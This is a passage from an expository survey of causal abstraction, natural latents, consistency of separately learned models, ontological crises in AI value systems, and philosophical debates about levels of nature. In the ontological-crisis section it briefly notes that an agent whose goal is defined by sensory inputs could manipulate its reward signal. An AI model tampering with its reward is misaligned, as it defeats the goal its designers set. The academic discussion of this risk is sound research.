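Beckers and Halpern (2018) object in *Abstracting Causal Models* that exact transformations can relate models that have nothing to do with each other. If two models allow no intervention except doing nothing, and each has only one outcome with positive probability, then each is an exact transformation of the other, whatever they describe. To fix this, Beckers and Halpern first propose the *uniform transformation*, which must work for every distribution over the detailed model's outside influences.

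A second loophole comes from choosing ω separately from τ. In one model, a second switch copies the first, and the only allowed action is to set the first. In another, the two switches are unrelated, and the only allowed action is to set both to the same position. Each model is a uniform transformation of the other, even though the switches are causally connected in only one of them.

Beckers and Halpern therefore use the coarse-graining map τ to determine which interventions correspond. A detailed intervention corresponds to a coarse one if τ maps the set of detailed states that remain possible to exactly the set of states that remain possible under the coarse intervention. Setting LDL to 150 and HDL to 50 corresponds to setting total cholesterol to 200, and so does setting LDL to 120 and HDL to 80. These two detailed interventions have different effects on the heart, so no model containing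 only total cholesterol and heart disease can be an abstraction of the detailed model. Setting LDL alone has no coarse counterpart, because it leaves many totals possible.

A *strong* abstraction also requires every possible coarse intervention to have a detailed counterpart, which is difficult when wholes overlap. Suppose a picture has 100 by 100 black or white pixels, and the coarse variables are the numbers of black pixels in the upper half and in the left half. The halves share 2,500 pixels, so the two counts can never differ by more than 2,500. An agent therefore can't set the counts independently and can only set them together.

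The strictest version is the *constructive* abstraction, in which each coarse variable summarises a separate group of detailed variables. Beckers and Halpern expect it to be the most common in practice, and conjecture that strong abstractions are always constructive under some minor conditions.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) turned this definition into an experiment. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and researchers suspect that one part of it stores the sum of the first two. They run the network on 4, 5 and 6, copy the contents of that part, and paste them into the same part while the network processes 1, 2 and 3. If the researchers are right, the output is 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 instead of 6. The paper applied such tests to two language models trained on a logic task. The more accurate model partly matched the proposed causal structure, and the other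 showed no sign of it.

### Which relations compose

For levels to form a stack, the abstraction relations between them must compose. If the houses are an abstraction of the rooms and the street is an abstraction of the houses, then the street must be an abstraction of the rooms.

| Relation | What it adds | Does it compose? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact transformation | the right coarse distribution under every allowed intervention | yes |
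| Uniform transformation | exactness for every distribution over outside influences | yes |
| Abstraction | τ determines which interventions correspond | yes, if both steps allow the same interventions at the middle level |
| Strong abstraction | a counterpart for every coarse intervention | Beckers and Halpern state no theorem |
| Constructive abstraction | a separate group of detailed variables for each coarse one | yes, for interventions that set whole groups |

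The proof that exact transformations compose takes two substitutions. Let τ₁ and ω₁ map the bottom level to the middle, and τ₂ and ω₂ map the middle to the top. Under do(i) at the bottom, the middle variables have the distribution that the middle model gives for do(ω₁(i)). If we then apply τ₂, the top variables have the distribution that the top model gives for do(ω₂(ω₁(i))). Beckers and Halpern prove the uniform case. The entries for abstractions and constructive abstractions follow from the same kind of substitution. The constructive case also uses the fact that merging separate groups of variables produces separate groups.

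The middle model must allow the same interventions in both steps. If the agent can heat single houses but the step up to the street covers only actions that heat the entire street, the two steps cannot be combined for actions that heat a single house.

### How errors combine

Approximate abstractions also need an error measure that composes, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, does not. Rischel and Weichwald describe two air conditioners, each with settings from 1 to 100, that influence a room's temperature. One simplification ignores the second air conditioner, and a further simplification ignores the first as well. For the action that sets both to 100, the two steps have errors of 0.22 and 0.39 by this measure, but the error of both steps together is 1.52. The original model puts the temperature above its lowest value in 39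 per cent of cases, and the final model in only about 1 per cent. Rischel and Weichwald also construct cases in which both steps have arbitrarily small errors and the combined error is arbitrarily large.

Their own measure uses the Jensen-Shannon distance. If a fair coin picks one of two distributions and an outcome is drawn from it, the distance between the distributions is the square root of the information, in bits, that the outcome gives about the coin flip. The error of an abstraction is the largest such distance over all coarse interventions. In the air conditioner example, the two steps have errors of 0.2 and 0.22, and their composition has an error of 0.37, less than the sum of the two.

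The combined error provably never exceeds the sum of the errors at each step, because the first step's error can't grow on the way up. The errors of nearly closed levels at most add for the same reason. The distance is at most 1, so the bound gives no useful guarantee at the top of ten levels with an error of 0.1 each.

Rischel and Weichwald also redefine a coarse intervention to include a probability distribution, specified by the modeller, over the ways of carrying it out. The ambiguity then counts as part of the error. Suppose the only available diets add 3 units of LDL for every unit of HDL. Raising total cholesterol by 20 units then adds 15 to LDL and 5 to HDL, and always raises the risk score by 10. Total cholesterol therefore has a definite effect for an agent limited to these diets, but not for one that can choose any diet. Two agents in the same world could disagree about whether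 a variable belongs in a causal model because different interventions are available to them.

An agent without access to the true model can estimate its own model's error with a guessing game. One player chooses an intervention, and a coin toss decides whether the outcome comes from a real experiment or from the agent's model. The other player sees the outcome and guesses its source. If a detailed model has already done well in this game, the abstraction error limits how much worse the coarse model can do, and finding this limit requires no new experiments.

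### A unification and its repair

Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, express these ideas in category theory, a branch of mathematics about how processes combine. They treat a causal model as a diagram of mechanisms, each of which produces a variable from its causes. An abstraction translates each coarse mechanism into a diagram of detailed ones and coarse-grains the variables. Running the detailed diagram and then coarse-graining must give the same distribution as coarse-graining first and then running the coarse mechanism. The coarse-graining maps then form what category theorists call a natural transformation, and because natural transformations compose, the abstractions do too.

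Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, found a flaw in Englberger and Dhami's claim that each type of intervention corresponds to exactly one diagram that uses no mechanism more than once. If X causes Y, there are two such diagrams from X to Y. One feeds the given value of X into Y's mechanism, and the other discards that value and generates a new one.

Lorenz and Tull repair the definition and show that it then covers only some constructive abstractions. Suppose Z causes both X and Y but always has the same value. A coarse model can leave Z out, treat X and Y as unrelated, and still predict every intervention on them correctly. But translating the coarse model's mechanisms for X and Y into detailed ones would use Z's mechanism twice, which the repaired definition forbids. It is an open question how many useful abstractions have this problem.

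Their own framework compares models by the questions they can be used to answer, such as what effect a given intervention has, and does not require the mechanisms to match. It covers constructive abstractions and also exact transformations, which Englberger and Dhami had left for future work.

### Factored spaces

All these relations keep the levels in separate models. Putting LDL, HDL and their total into one model creates a different difficulty, because the components determine the total. *Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) gives the total no equation, only the constraint that it equals the sum of its components. If someone raises the total while both components keep their equations, the model has no solution. The modeller has to remove one component's equation, and that component's value then follows from the total and the other component.

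Ordinary causal graphs, which draw an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, also handle such variables badly. Suppose a heating bill depends on the temperature, and a graph includes the temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. Given the Celsius figure, the Fahrenheit figure adds no information about the bill, so a graph that represents this independence can't have an arrow between Fahrenheit and the bill. The same argument rules out an arrow between Celsius and the bill. Without either arrow, the graph implies that the bill doesn't depend on the temperature.

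*Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Mayer and colleagues, 2024) replaces the graph with a list of independent factors, and every variable at every level is a function of these factors. A variable's *history* is the smallest set of factors that determines it. In the heating example, the two factors are the temperature and everything else that affects the bill. The Celsius and Fahrenheit variables each have only the temperature in their history, while the bill has both factors.

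Histories can also be conditional on what an observer knows. Once the observer knows the Celsius figure, the Fahrenheit figure is a constant with an empty history, and vice versa, so no contradiction arises. Conditioning can also enlarge a history. If LDL and HDL are separate factors, their histories don't overlap, but for someone who knows their total, each history includes both factors, because raising one means lowering the other.

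The main theorem states that two variables have non-overlapping histories given a third exactly when they are independent given that third variable under every probability distribution in which the factors are independent. This distinguishes structural independence from independence that holds only for particular probabilities. For example, two fair coins X and Y are each independent of their XOR, but the history of the XOR includes both coins and so overlaps with the history of X. If Y lands heads 60 per cent of the time, X and the XOR are no longer independent.

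Histories also order variables, with one variable coming before another if its history is part of the other's. LDL comes before total cholesterol, and on the street, each house's temperature comes before the number of warm houses. But a history shows only which factors could change a variable, not which of them a particular action changes. The history of total cholesterol contains two factors, so "set it to 200" is still ambiguous.

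### Scoring every scale

Like closure, interventional agreement doesn't determine how many levels to keep, since a model that gives every state the same value and a copy of the detailed model both pass the test. Even eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways. The theory of causal emergence is meant to identify the few groupings that matter.

*Causal Emergence 2.0* motivates this with the example of a thermostat. The exact positions and speeds of all the particles in a room would be sufficient to predict the thermostat's reading, but not necessary, since many other arrangements would give the same reading. The room's temperature is both sufficient and necessary.

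Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, turn sufficiency and necessity into a score for each partition. Let n be the number of groups, C the group an experimenter puts the system into, with each equally likely, and E the group it is in one step later:

determinism = 1 − H(E|C)/log₂ n

degeneracy = 1 − H(E)/log₂ n

score = determinism − degeneracy = I(C;E)/log₂ n

Determinism is high when each cause has a predictable effect, and degeneracy is high when many causes lead to the same effect. The score is 1 if every state leads to its own unique successor and 0 if the present state has no influence on the next.

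The room with a lamp from the previous section shows how the scores work. When a group contains several states, the calculation averages their transition probabilities.

| Description | Groups | I(C;E) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature and lamp | 4 | 0.712 bits | 0.356 |
| Temperature, and the lamp only if warm | 3 | 0.580 bits | 0.366 |
| Temperature, and the lamp only if cold | 3 | 0.561 bits | 0.354 |
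| Temperature | 2 | 0.531 bits | 0.531 |
| Lamp | 2 | 0.091 bits | 0.091 |

A partition's gain is its score minus the highest score of any finer partition on a path up to it. *Causal Emergence 2.0* calculated gains along one chosen path, but Jansma and Hoel consider all paths. The best of the three finer partitions below the temperature scores 0.366, so the temperature's gain is 0.165. The lamp scores less than the full description below it, so the method drops it.

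In Jansma and Hoel's six-state example, the full description scores 0.63. A typical coarse-graining lowers the score to 0.13, but merging the states into the right pairs raises it to 0.84. A five-state example has one state that the system only leaves, two that it cycles between, and two where it ends up. Only five of the 52 partitions have a positive gain, and the one that separates these three roles has the largest.

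A positive gain doesn't guarantee predictive agreement. The second description in the table gains 0.010 over the full one, but it isn't a closed level. It doesn't record whether the lamp is on in a cold room, and the probability that a cold room becomes warm with its lamp on is 0.10 if the lamp is already on and 0.05 if it is off. Jansma and Hoel acknowledge that the partitions they keep need not be dynamically consistent. They report that checking for consistency made no significant difference to their results, but they don't show the data.

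A level can also be closed without scoring higher than the level below it. A clock that moves from each of its twelve hours to the next scores 1. Whether the hour is odd or even determines whether the next hour is odd or even, but this coarser description can't improve on that score. The method finds higher levels only where the lowest-level description is noisy or different states lead to the same successor. It would therefore find none in a complete description of a classical gas, because the laws of classical mechanics are deterministic and reversible.

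### The objection to equal weights

Critics of causal emergence object to giving every state equal probability. Suppose a machine has four trays and a ball. Each hour, if the ball is in one of the first three trays, the machine puts it in one of those three at random. If the ball is in the fourth tray, it stays there. With equal weights on the four trays, the ball's present position gives 0.81 bits of information about its next one, and the score is 0.41. If we merge the first three trays and give the two groups equal weights, the information rises to 1 bit and the score to 1.

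The two calculations describe different experiments. The ball goes in the fourth tray a quarter of the time in the first and half the time in the second. If we use the first experiment at both levels, the information is 0.81 bits at each.

Jansma and Hoel reply that each level should have its own experiment. To learn what a light switch does, we compare up with down without counting how many arrangements of atoms correspond to each. They argue that weights inherited from the level below would only describe what someone observes at the higher level while intervening at the lower one. They add that emergence doesn't depend on equal weights. The trays support this, since the score still rises from 0.41 to 0.81 with inherited weights.

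But that remaining rise comes entirely from dividing by log₂ n, which is 2 for four trays and 1 for two groups. With inherited weights, the coarse cause and effect are functions of the detailed ones, so coarse-graining can never increase the information in bits. An agent with little memory has good reason to want more predictive information per stored bit, so the score is a sensible guide to which levels it should keep. The score is weaker evidence that the higher level has causal influence that the lower one lacks.

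### Natural latents and interventions

No published theorem appears to derive interventional agreement from the existence of a natural latent. The theorems on natural latents use only probabilities, which can't establish this agreement on their own. In the two-room house, a thermostat controls both rooms. Suppose that in another house only the first room has a heater, and its warmth always spreads to the second. The two rooms' temperatures match in each house, so both houses have the same joint distribution and the same natural latent. But overriding the heating in the first room changes the second room's temperature only in the house with one heater.

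Redundancy makes some natural latents hard to change. An agent can read the temperature of the thermostat-controlled house from any one room, but heating or cooling that room doesn't change the temperature of the house. The agent has to adjust the thermostat or change every room.

A limited link does follow if the agent knows more about the causes. Suppose X causes Y, Y doesn't cause X, and nothing else influences both. Setting X to x then has the same effect on Y as observing x. If Λ is an exact natural latent over X and Y, it is a function of X and contains everything that X reveals about Y. So

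P(y | do(x)) = P(y | x) = P(y | λ(x))

and any two settings of X with the same value of Λ have the same effect on Y. Slow variables approximately meet this condition. If a room's temperature rarely changes and its lamp switches often, someone who makes the room warm can leave the lamp on or off with almost no difference to the room's state ten hours later.

This argument covers only settings of X that sometimes occur without intervention, because the joint distribution does not define conditional probabilities for the others. If the warm houses on the street have always formed an unbroken row, a natural latent learned from watching them cannot be used to predict what happens when someone heats alternate houses.

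## Whether separately learned models fit one joint distribution

The theorems on natural latents start from a single joint distribution over the observed variables. If an agent computes all its description levels from that distribution, those levels can't contradict each other.

Wentworth and Lorell require the two agents they compare to share one joint distribution. In condensation, the given variables all belong to one probability space. *Condensation* compares this space to the underlying reality that an agent's existing concepts describe.

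MIRI describes an embedded agent as having several models that may contradict each other. The agent learned them at different times and from different evidence, so there may be no joint distribution that fits them all.

### Three bits that cannot all differ

Suppose an agent has probability distributions over several overlapping sets of variables. The marginal problem is to determine whether one joint distribution over all the variables could have produced them. Jha and Nechita (2024), in *On random classical marginal problems with applications to quantum information theory*, trace the problem to work by Hoeffding in 1940 and Fréchet in 1951. Any two of the distributions must give the same probabilities for the variables they share, but Jha and Nechita show with a three-bit example that this is not enough.

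Three houses, A, B and C, can each be warm or cold. One model covers A and B and predicts that exactly one of them is warm, with equal probability for each. A second model predicts the same for B and C, and a third for A and C. Each house is warm with probability 1/2 in both models that include it, so the models agree wherever they overlap. But if A differs from B and B differs from C, then A and C must be the same, which the third model rules out, so no joint distribution over the three houses fits all three models.

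Each pair also has an exact natural latent. The states of A and B determine each other, so A's state satisfies both redundancy and mediation. An agent could therefore learn three exact natural latents, one for each pair, even though no single joint distribution is consistent with all three.

If the agent recorded all three houses on the same evenings, the three models must fit one joint distribution, because the frequencies in that record are themselves a joint distribution. Models that don't fit one must therefore come from evidence gathered on different evenings, and something must have changed in between.

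Weaker relationships can conflict too. At most two of the three pairs can differ on any evening, so the three probabilities of differing can't add up to more than 2. Three pairs can therefore fit one joint distribution if each differs 60 per cent of the time, but not if each differs 70 per cent of the time.

### When agreement on overlaps is enough

In 1962, Nikolai Vorob'ev proved that models that agree on their shared variables are guaranteed to fit some joint distribution if and only if the sets of variables they cover are acyclic. *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings* (Atserias and Kolaitis, 2020) derives this result and a 1983 theorem about database tables from a more general theorem.

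*On monogamy of non-locality and macroscopic averages* (2014) describes a simple test for whether the models' sets of variables are acyclic. The test repeatedly removes any variable that appears in only one model and any model whose remaining variables all appear in another, until neither kind of removal is possible. The sets are acyclic if nothing is left.

A model of A and B and a model of B and C pass this test. If they agree about B, one joint distribution that fits both is

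P(a,b,c) = P(a,b) · P(b,c) / P(b)

This formula makes A and C independent given B, so B mediates between them. Atserias and Kolaitis prove that it has the highest entropy of any joint distribution that fits both models. But neither model contains evidence for the independence that the formula assumes, and the true joint distribution may be different.

Tree-shaped hierarchies are acyclic. Suppose one model relates the number of warm houses on the street, K, to the ten house temperatures, and ten more models each relate one house's temperature to the states of its rooms. Each room appears in only one model, so we can cross out the rooms. Each house's model then contains only that house's temperature, which the street's model already includes. An agent can therefore learn the eleven models separately and check only that they agree on ten probabilities, one for each house being warm. The same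 holds for any hierarchy in which every part belongs to a single whole and each model covers one whole and its direct parts.

When hierarchies overlap, separately learned models can agree about every component they share and still fit no joint distribution. A machine with two modules, each containing a gear and a pulley, has a kind hierarchy and a part-whole hierarchy over the same components. An agent might learn one model of the two gears, one of the two pulleys and one of each module. These four models form a ring, with each component appearing in two of them. Suppose every model gives each of its components a probability of 1/2 of being worn. In the first three models, the two gears always match, the two pulleys always match, and the first module's gear matches its pulley. Together these imply that the second module's gear and pulley also match, but in the fourth model exactly one of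 them is always worn. The same pattern appears in physics as the Popescu-Rohrlich box, a standard example in the study of quantum correlations.

Adding a variable for the whole machine to all four models doesn't help, because every component still appears in two of them. Two wider models would restore the guarantee, one covering both gears and the first pulley, and the other covering both pulleys and the second gear. But the agent would then also have to learn how the first pulley relates to the second gear, although they are different kinds of component in different modules.

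Without the guarantee, models may still fit together, and Jha and Nechita study how often randomly chosen models of pairs do. Suppose fair bits form a ring, and for each neighbouring pair we pick a random number between 0 and 1 as the probability that the two bits differ. The models then fit together a third of the time for three bits, two thirds of the time for four, and more than 99.9 per cent of the time for ten. However, the failures occur where each bit predicts the next well, especially in long rings. Pairs have good natural latents under the same condition, so these figures probably overstate how often models would fit together in a hierarchy built from natural latents.

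### Two levels with different answers

Models at different levels can also disagree directly about an event they both cover. Suppose an agent has read the thermometers in two houses, but never on the same evening. Each house was warm half the time, and the agent's low-level model treats the houses as independent. The agent also has a high-level model, learned from a shared fuel meter that shows how many of the houses are warm.

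| | Both cold | One warm | Both warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low-level model** | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| **High-level model** | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| **Average of the two** | 0.325 | 0.35 | 0.325 |
| **Product of the two, rescaled** | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The probability that both houses are warm is 0.25 in one model and 0.40 in the other. Forecasters have the same problem when they predict a company's total sales and each branch's sales separately. *Coherent Hierarchical Forecasting for Proportion and Discrete Time Series* (2026) lists their main remedies: add up the lowest-level forecasts, split the highest-level forecast, start from a middle level and add up for the levels above and split for those below, or adjust all the forecasts together.

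The agent's simplest choice is to trust the finer model, which means coarse-graining it to get 0.25 and ignoring the meter. But *Nonlinear reconciliation* (2025) points out that data at the lowest level are often noisy. Anything the low-level model leaves out also affects the total. For ten houses, a model that assumes independence gives a probability of about 0.001 that all are warm, even if a shared fuel supply makes the true probability close to one half.

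To trust the coarser model, the agent needs a distribution of low-level states given the high-level one:

P_new(x) = P_high(k) · P_low(x|k)

Here x is a detailed state and k is the number of warm houses in it. In the low-level model, when only one house is warm, it is equally likely to be either one. The new probabilities are therefore 0.4 for both cold, 0.1 for each house alone being warm, and 0.4 for both warm. The high-level model has changed a low-level prediction by raising the probability that one house is warm, given that the other is, from 0.5 to 0.8.

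P_low(x|k) is easy to supply for two houses but harder for more. If five of ten houses in a ring are warm, the agent has to spread the probability over 252 arrangements, all of which give the same total on the meter. How it spreads the probability matters because the arrangement determines how many houses will be warm an hour later. *Structural hierarchical learning for energy networks* (2023) describes how forecasters split a total using past or predicted proportions, but these give each house's share, not the arrangement. The agent could take the arrangement from its low-level model, but it has decided not to trust that model.

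This is easier if the high-level variable is a natural latent, because the low-level variables are then independent given its value, and the agent needs only a separate distribution for each one. For a house with a thermostat, the agent needs to know only how each room behaves when the house is warm and when it is cold. K is not a natural latent of the ten houses, so the agent also needs to know how the houses vary together.

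Revising both models requires knowing how reliable each one is. Averaging them with equal weights, which assumes they are equally reliable, gives 0.325 for both houses being warm. *Modeling uncertainty in the covariance matrix for probabilistic forecast reconciliation* (2025) instead treats the forecasts at all levels as one joint distribution that includes impossible combinations, such as a total of two with only one warm house, and then conditions on the levels being consistent. If the two models' errors are independent, this amounts to multiplying their probabilities and rescaling, which gives 1/3 for each outcome.

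Independence is a risky assumption here. If both models had given 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25, the same calculation would have produced 0.17, 0.67 and 0.17, even though the models already agreed. The calculation counts the same uncertainty as two separate pieces of evidence. The agent therefore has to know how the models' errors are related, and it can only learn that from occasions when it used both models.

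In this example, the agent can keep everything it has observed and drop only the assumption that the houses are independent, for which it had no evidence. The thermometers showed that each house is warm half the time, and this remains true in the distribution that matches the meter. The conflict would be more serious if the high-level model gave probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 for zero, one and two warm houses. The average number of warm houses would then be 1.4, but two houses that are each warm half the time must average 1. No joint distribution could fit both sets of observations, so at least one set would have to be wrong or come from different conditions.

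More data can also settle the matter, because both models make predictions about the meter. If the high-level model is right, each evening's reading provides an average of 0.28 bits of evidence for it over the low-level model. About 24 evenings would typically give odds of 100 to 1. This doesn't work for events that happen only once.

### Carrying a goal into a new model

Revising its model of the world can leave an agent unsure what it wants. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) studies such *ontological crises*. An agent's ontology is its model of the world, including the states and objects in it. For example, an agent might aim to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it adopts quantum theory, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it may no longer be able to tell which states satisfy its goal.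 MIRI leaves open what happens to people's values if their high-level models change radically.

A designer could define the goal by the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when the ontology changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the world, and an agent could manipulate the system that produces its reward signal.

De Blanc's method looks for a map φ from the new ontology to the old one. For each new state, φ gives a probability distribution over old states, and the value of the new state is the average value of the old states under that distribution. A second map goes from the old ontology to the new one. De Blanc calls it φ⁻¹, although it need not be an exact inverse.

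The method chooses the two maps so that each model can simulate the other. For every action, translating a new state into the old ontology, predicting the result there, and translating it back should give nearly the same answer as predicting directly with the new model. The same should hold in the other direction, and the models should also agree about what the agent will see. De Blanc measures the total mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence and searches for the maps that minimise it. This is an approximate form of predictive agreement for every available action. The map φ⁻¹ also supplies a distribution over new states given an old one, which an agent needs if it trusts its coarser model.

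De Blanc tests the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four cells. The agent can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. In the best of ten runs, φ matches the new ends with the old ends, the second cell with the old second cell, and the fourth with the old third. It splits the middle cell about equally between the old second and third cells. The right end has a value of 1 and every other cell 0, as one would hope.

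This case is easy because the agent can see the right end. Suppose its goal had been to stand in the old third cell. The map would give the new fourth cell a value of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5, so the agent would go to the fourth. That is correct if the designer meant "one step from the right end", but not if the designer meant "two steps from the left end". Both descriptions referred to the same cell in the old corridor, so neither model contains information about which one the designer meant.

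The method returns a map even when the thing the agent valued has no counterpart in the new ontology. A large remaining mismatch could be a sign of this, but de Blanc doesn't propose a threshold. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and leaves several cases open, including continuous models, models with different time steps and agents whose sensors change.

### Networks of causal models

Recent work on agreement between separate models uses sheaf theory, the mathematics of how local information combines into a whole. In *The Relativity of Causal Knowledge*, D'Acunto and Battiloro (2025) apply it to a network of agents that each have their own causal model. They reject the search for one true causal description of a system. Two agents can communicate if their models share an abstraction, a coarser model in which actions have matching effects.

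In their example, Alice's model has three variables, Bob's has five and Carol's has three. Alice and Bob share one coarse variable, which summarises two of Alice's variables and three of Bob's. Bob and Carol share another, which summarises three of Bob's variables and two of Carol's. Only one of Bob's variables contributes to both summaries. Bob receives no direct information about Alice's third variable, and anything Carol learns about Alice's model must pass through both summaries. What one agent can learn about another's model therefore depends on the path between them.

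D'Acunto and Battiloro define a global section as a choice of one distribution for each agent such that every two linked agents agree on their common abstraction. This agreement on overlaps doesn't guarantee that a joint distribution exists. Their models use continuous variables, but the three-bit example has a continuous version. Suppose three agents each model a different pair of three standard normal variables, and each pair has a correlation of −0.9. The agents agree on the distribution of each variable, so their models form a global section. But three variables can't all have the same pairwise correlation if it is below −0.5, so no joint distribution fits all three models.

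In *Networks of Causal Abstractions*, D'Acunto, Di Lorenzo and Barbarossa (2025) apply the framework to models at different levels of detail. A linear map turns each finer model into a coarser one, and a reverse map embeds the coarser model in the finer one. The network is consistent if embedding a coarse model and then coarse-graining it always returns the original. They prove that consistency alone doesn't guarantee a global section, because the maps along different links may have no direction of variation in common. If a global section exists, the models can reach one by repeatedly mixing their distributions with translated versions of their neighbours' distributions, provided each model always keeps some weight on its own distribution.

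This kind of agreement is too strong a requirement for levels of description. In a global section, the finer distribution must be exactly the embedding of the coarser one. If the fine model contains the temperatures of two houses and the coarse model contains their average, the houses must always have the same temperature. In the paper's worked example, the fine model has three variables and two coarse models have two each. D'Acunto and colleagues computed both coarse distributions from the fine one, so the levels started out consistent. But after 100 rounds of mixing, all three distributions had collapsed onto lines, and the fine model had lost most of its detail.

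D'Acunto and colleagues also define smoothness, a weaker condition than forming a global section. It measures how closely each coarse model matches the coarse-grained version of the finer one. Exact smoothness allows the fine model to contain detail that the coarse one lacks, so it seems the better test for a hierarchy.

The mixing procedure revises all the models at once, and the result depends on how much weight each model gives its neighbours. The modeller chooses these weights and can set them so that a suspect model has no influence on the others. D'Acunto and colleagues tested their method for learning the maps on a five-agent trading system built from real industry-portfolio returns. The method recovered the links with high precision, but from distributions that already formed a global section. It also needs no data from interventions, so models that match on everything observed could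 still predict different effects of an action.

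## Whether the world has a single stack of levels

An agent could reconcile its models more easily if every description belonged to one of a few levels that applied everywhere, because it would know which models to compare and in what order. Biology textbooks often present nature as a single stack of such levels, but philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether that stack exists.

### Six levels for everything

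The most explicit proposal is Oppenheim and Putnam's *Unity of Science as a Working Hypothesis* (1958). Its six levels, from elementary particles to social groups, were meant as steps toward explaining every science by physics. One theory "micro-reduces" another if it explains everything the other does and deals with the parts of the other theory's objects. These reductions can be chained. Nobody could derive a person's behaviour directly from particle physics, but psychology might reduce to neuroscience, neuroscience to biochemistry, and biochemistry to atomic physics.

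Oppenheim and Putnam require more than complete division into things from the next level down. Nothing may have a part from a higher level, and each level must have its own fixed list of theoretical terms. Without such lists, someone could call an atom "Tran" if it belongs to a transparent substance, and then "explain" why water is transparent by saying that its atoms are Tran. The same kind of relabelling makes nesting too easy to satisfy.

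A dog breaks the rule about complete division, because collagen and other large molecules outside its cells hold its tissues together. Oppenheim and Putnam discuss a similar mixture, a man in a phone booth, and conclude that it belongs to no level. They consider this harmless because a theory of people and a theory of phone booths would jointly cover it. One could treat the dog the same way, as cells plus collagen, but then it would have no level of its own. Another of their rules assigns a whole to any level that contains all its parts. Cells consist of molecules and so count as molecular too, so this rule would put the dog on the molecular level with the phone booth.

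### The two watchmakers

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) gives a reason to expect levels even where no tidy scheme fits. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, build watches with 1,000 parts. Whenever the phone rings, the unfinished assembly falls apart. Tempus builds each watch in one go, so he loses all his work on it. Hora makes stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch. Each watch takes him 111 assemblies of ten pieces each, but when he is interrupted he loses only the one he is working on.

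Let p be the chance of an interruption while adding a part, and Sₖ the average number of steps needed to complete an assembly of k parts. Adding the last part takes 1/(1 − p) attempts on average, and each attempt first requires the other k − 1 parts to be in place. So

Sₖ = (1 + Sₖ₋₁)/(1 − p), which gives Sₖ = [(1 − p)⁻ᵏ − 1]/p

| Chance of interruption per part | Tempus | Hora | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
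| 0.1 per cent | 1,720 steps | 1,116 steps | 1.5 |
| 1 per cent | 2,316,257 steps | 1,174 steps | 1,973 |
| 2 per cent | 30 billion steps | 1,243 steps | 24 million |

Simon used 1 per cent and mistakenly got a ratio of about 4,000. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion of* Simon's paper, traces the mistake to counting the work lost per interruption instead of per assembly, and gives the corrected figures for 1 per cent. The other rows show that the advantage of stable units depends heavily on how often work is interrupted.

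Simon concludes that evolution produces hierarchies because other complex forms would take too long to appear. Mitochondria fit this account because they descend from free-living bacteria, which were stable units before they became parts of larger cells. Tissues and organs do not fit, because they never lived independently before becoming parts of animals. Potochnik points out in *Our World Isn't Organized into Levels* that Simon counts them as levels anyway, although they belong to an ordering based on development. Simon's argument also gives no reason for the units in one kind of system to match those in another, so it supports hierarchies within systems but not a single stack shared by all of them.

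### Rooms, cubicles and chemical bonds

Simon's other argument concerns how systems change. He imagines a building with perfectly insulating outer walls, thick walls between its rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. At first the temperature varies from cubicle to cubicle. After a few hours it is nearly even within each room but still differs between rooms, and after several days it is nearly even throughout the building. Simon calls a system like this nearly decomposable, because each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run the others affect it only through their averages.

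Suppose two rooms have two cubicles each. For every degree of difference, a cubicle warms or cools by 1 degree an hour toward its neighbour in the same room, and by 0.01 degrees an hour toward the cubicle across the thick wall. Differences within a room then shrink roughly as e^(−2t), where t is the time in hours, and the difference between the rooms' averages shrinks as e^(−0.02t). After three hours, about 0.2 per cent of the difference within each room is left, and 94 per cent of the difference between the rooms. Room temperature can then be measured in any of the room's cubicles, and the two room temperatures are enough to predict what they will be later. The rooms therefore form a level by both standards, natural latents and closure. This level is temporary, because once the whole building is at one temperature, every room has the same latent.

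Chemistry has similar gaps. Covalent bonds, which hold atoms together in molecules, have energies of about 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, while the hydrogen bonds between molecules have about 10. If we ignore every bond weaker than a covalent one, matter separates into molecules. Simon attributes the gap to atoms' limited capacity for strong bonds. The atoms in a water molecule use up that capacity on each other, so only weaker forces link one molecule to the next.

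Not every system has such gaps. In an economy, consumption has strong links to most industries, so Simon treats it as an exception. The bloodstream is a similar exception in an animal, because it carries adrenaline to the heart, lungs and liver almost at once.

Simon also admits that complex systems without a hierarchy might largely escape our notice, because understanding them would take more memory and computation than people have. An embedded agent has the same limitation, so finding hierarchies wherever it looks is weak evidence that the world as a whole has one.

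### Peaks and thickets

William Wimsatt, who took inspiration from Simon, thinks that levels are real but don't occur everywhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he pictures a graph of regularity and predictability against size. Levels are the peaks of this graph, the sizes at which things behave regularly and interact mainly with each other.

It is hard to say what the vertical axis of this graph measures, or how to count regularities at a given size. The horizontal axis is also a problem, because cells vary too much in size to form a narrow peak. A bacterium may be a thousandth of a millimetre long, while some nerve cells have fibres longer than a metre. Wimsatt answers that a real level should show up under several independent criteria, so the failure of one criterion doesn't matter much.

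Wimsatt replaces levels with "perspectives" where the relations between parts and wholes become too complicated. Anatomy, physiology and genetics each describe an organism with their own variables, and none of them describes the parts of another. He uses the term "causal thicket" for cases where even perspectives break down and it is unclear which one a problem belongs to. He considers psychology and social life to be mostly thickets. *The Ontology of Complex Systems* (Wimsatt, 1994) adds that the physical sciences also need all three categories.

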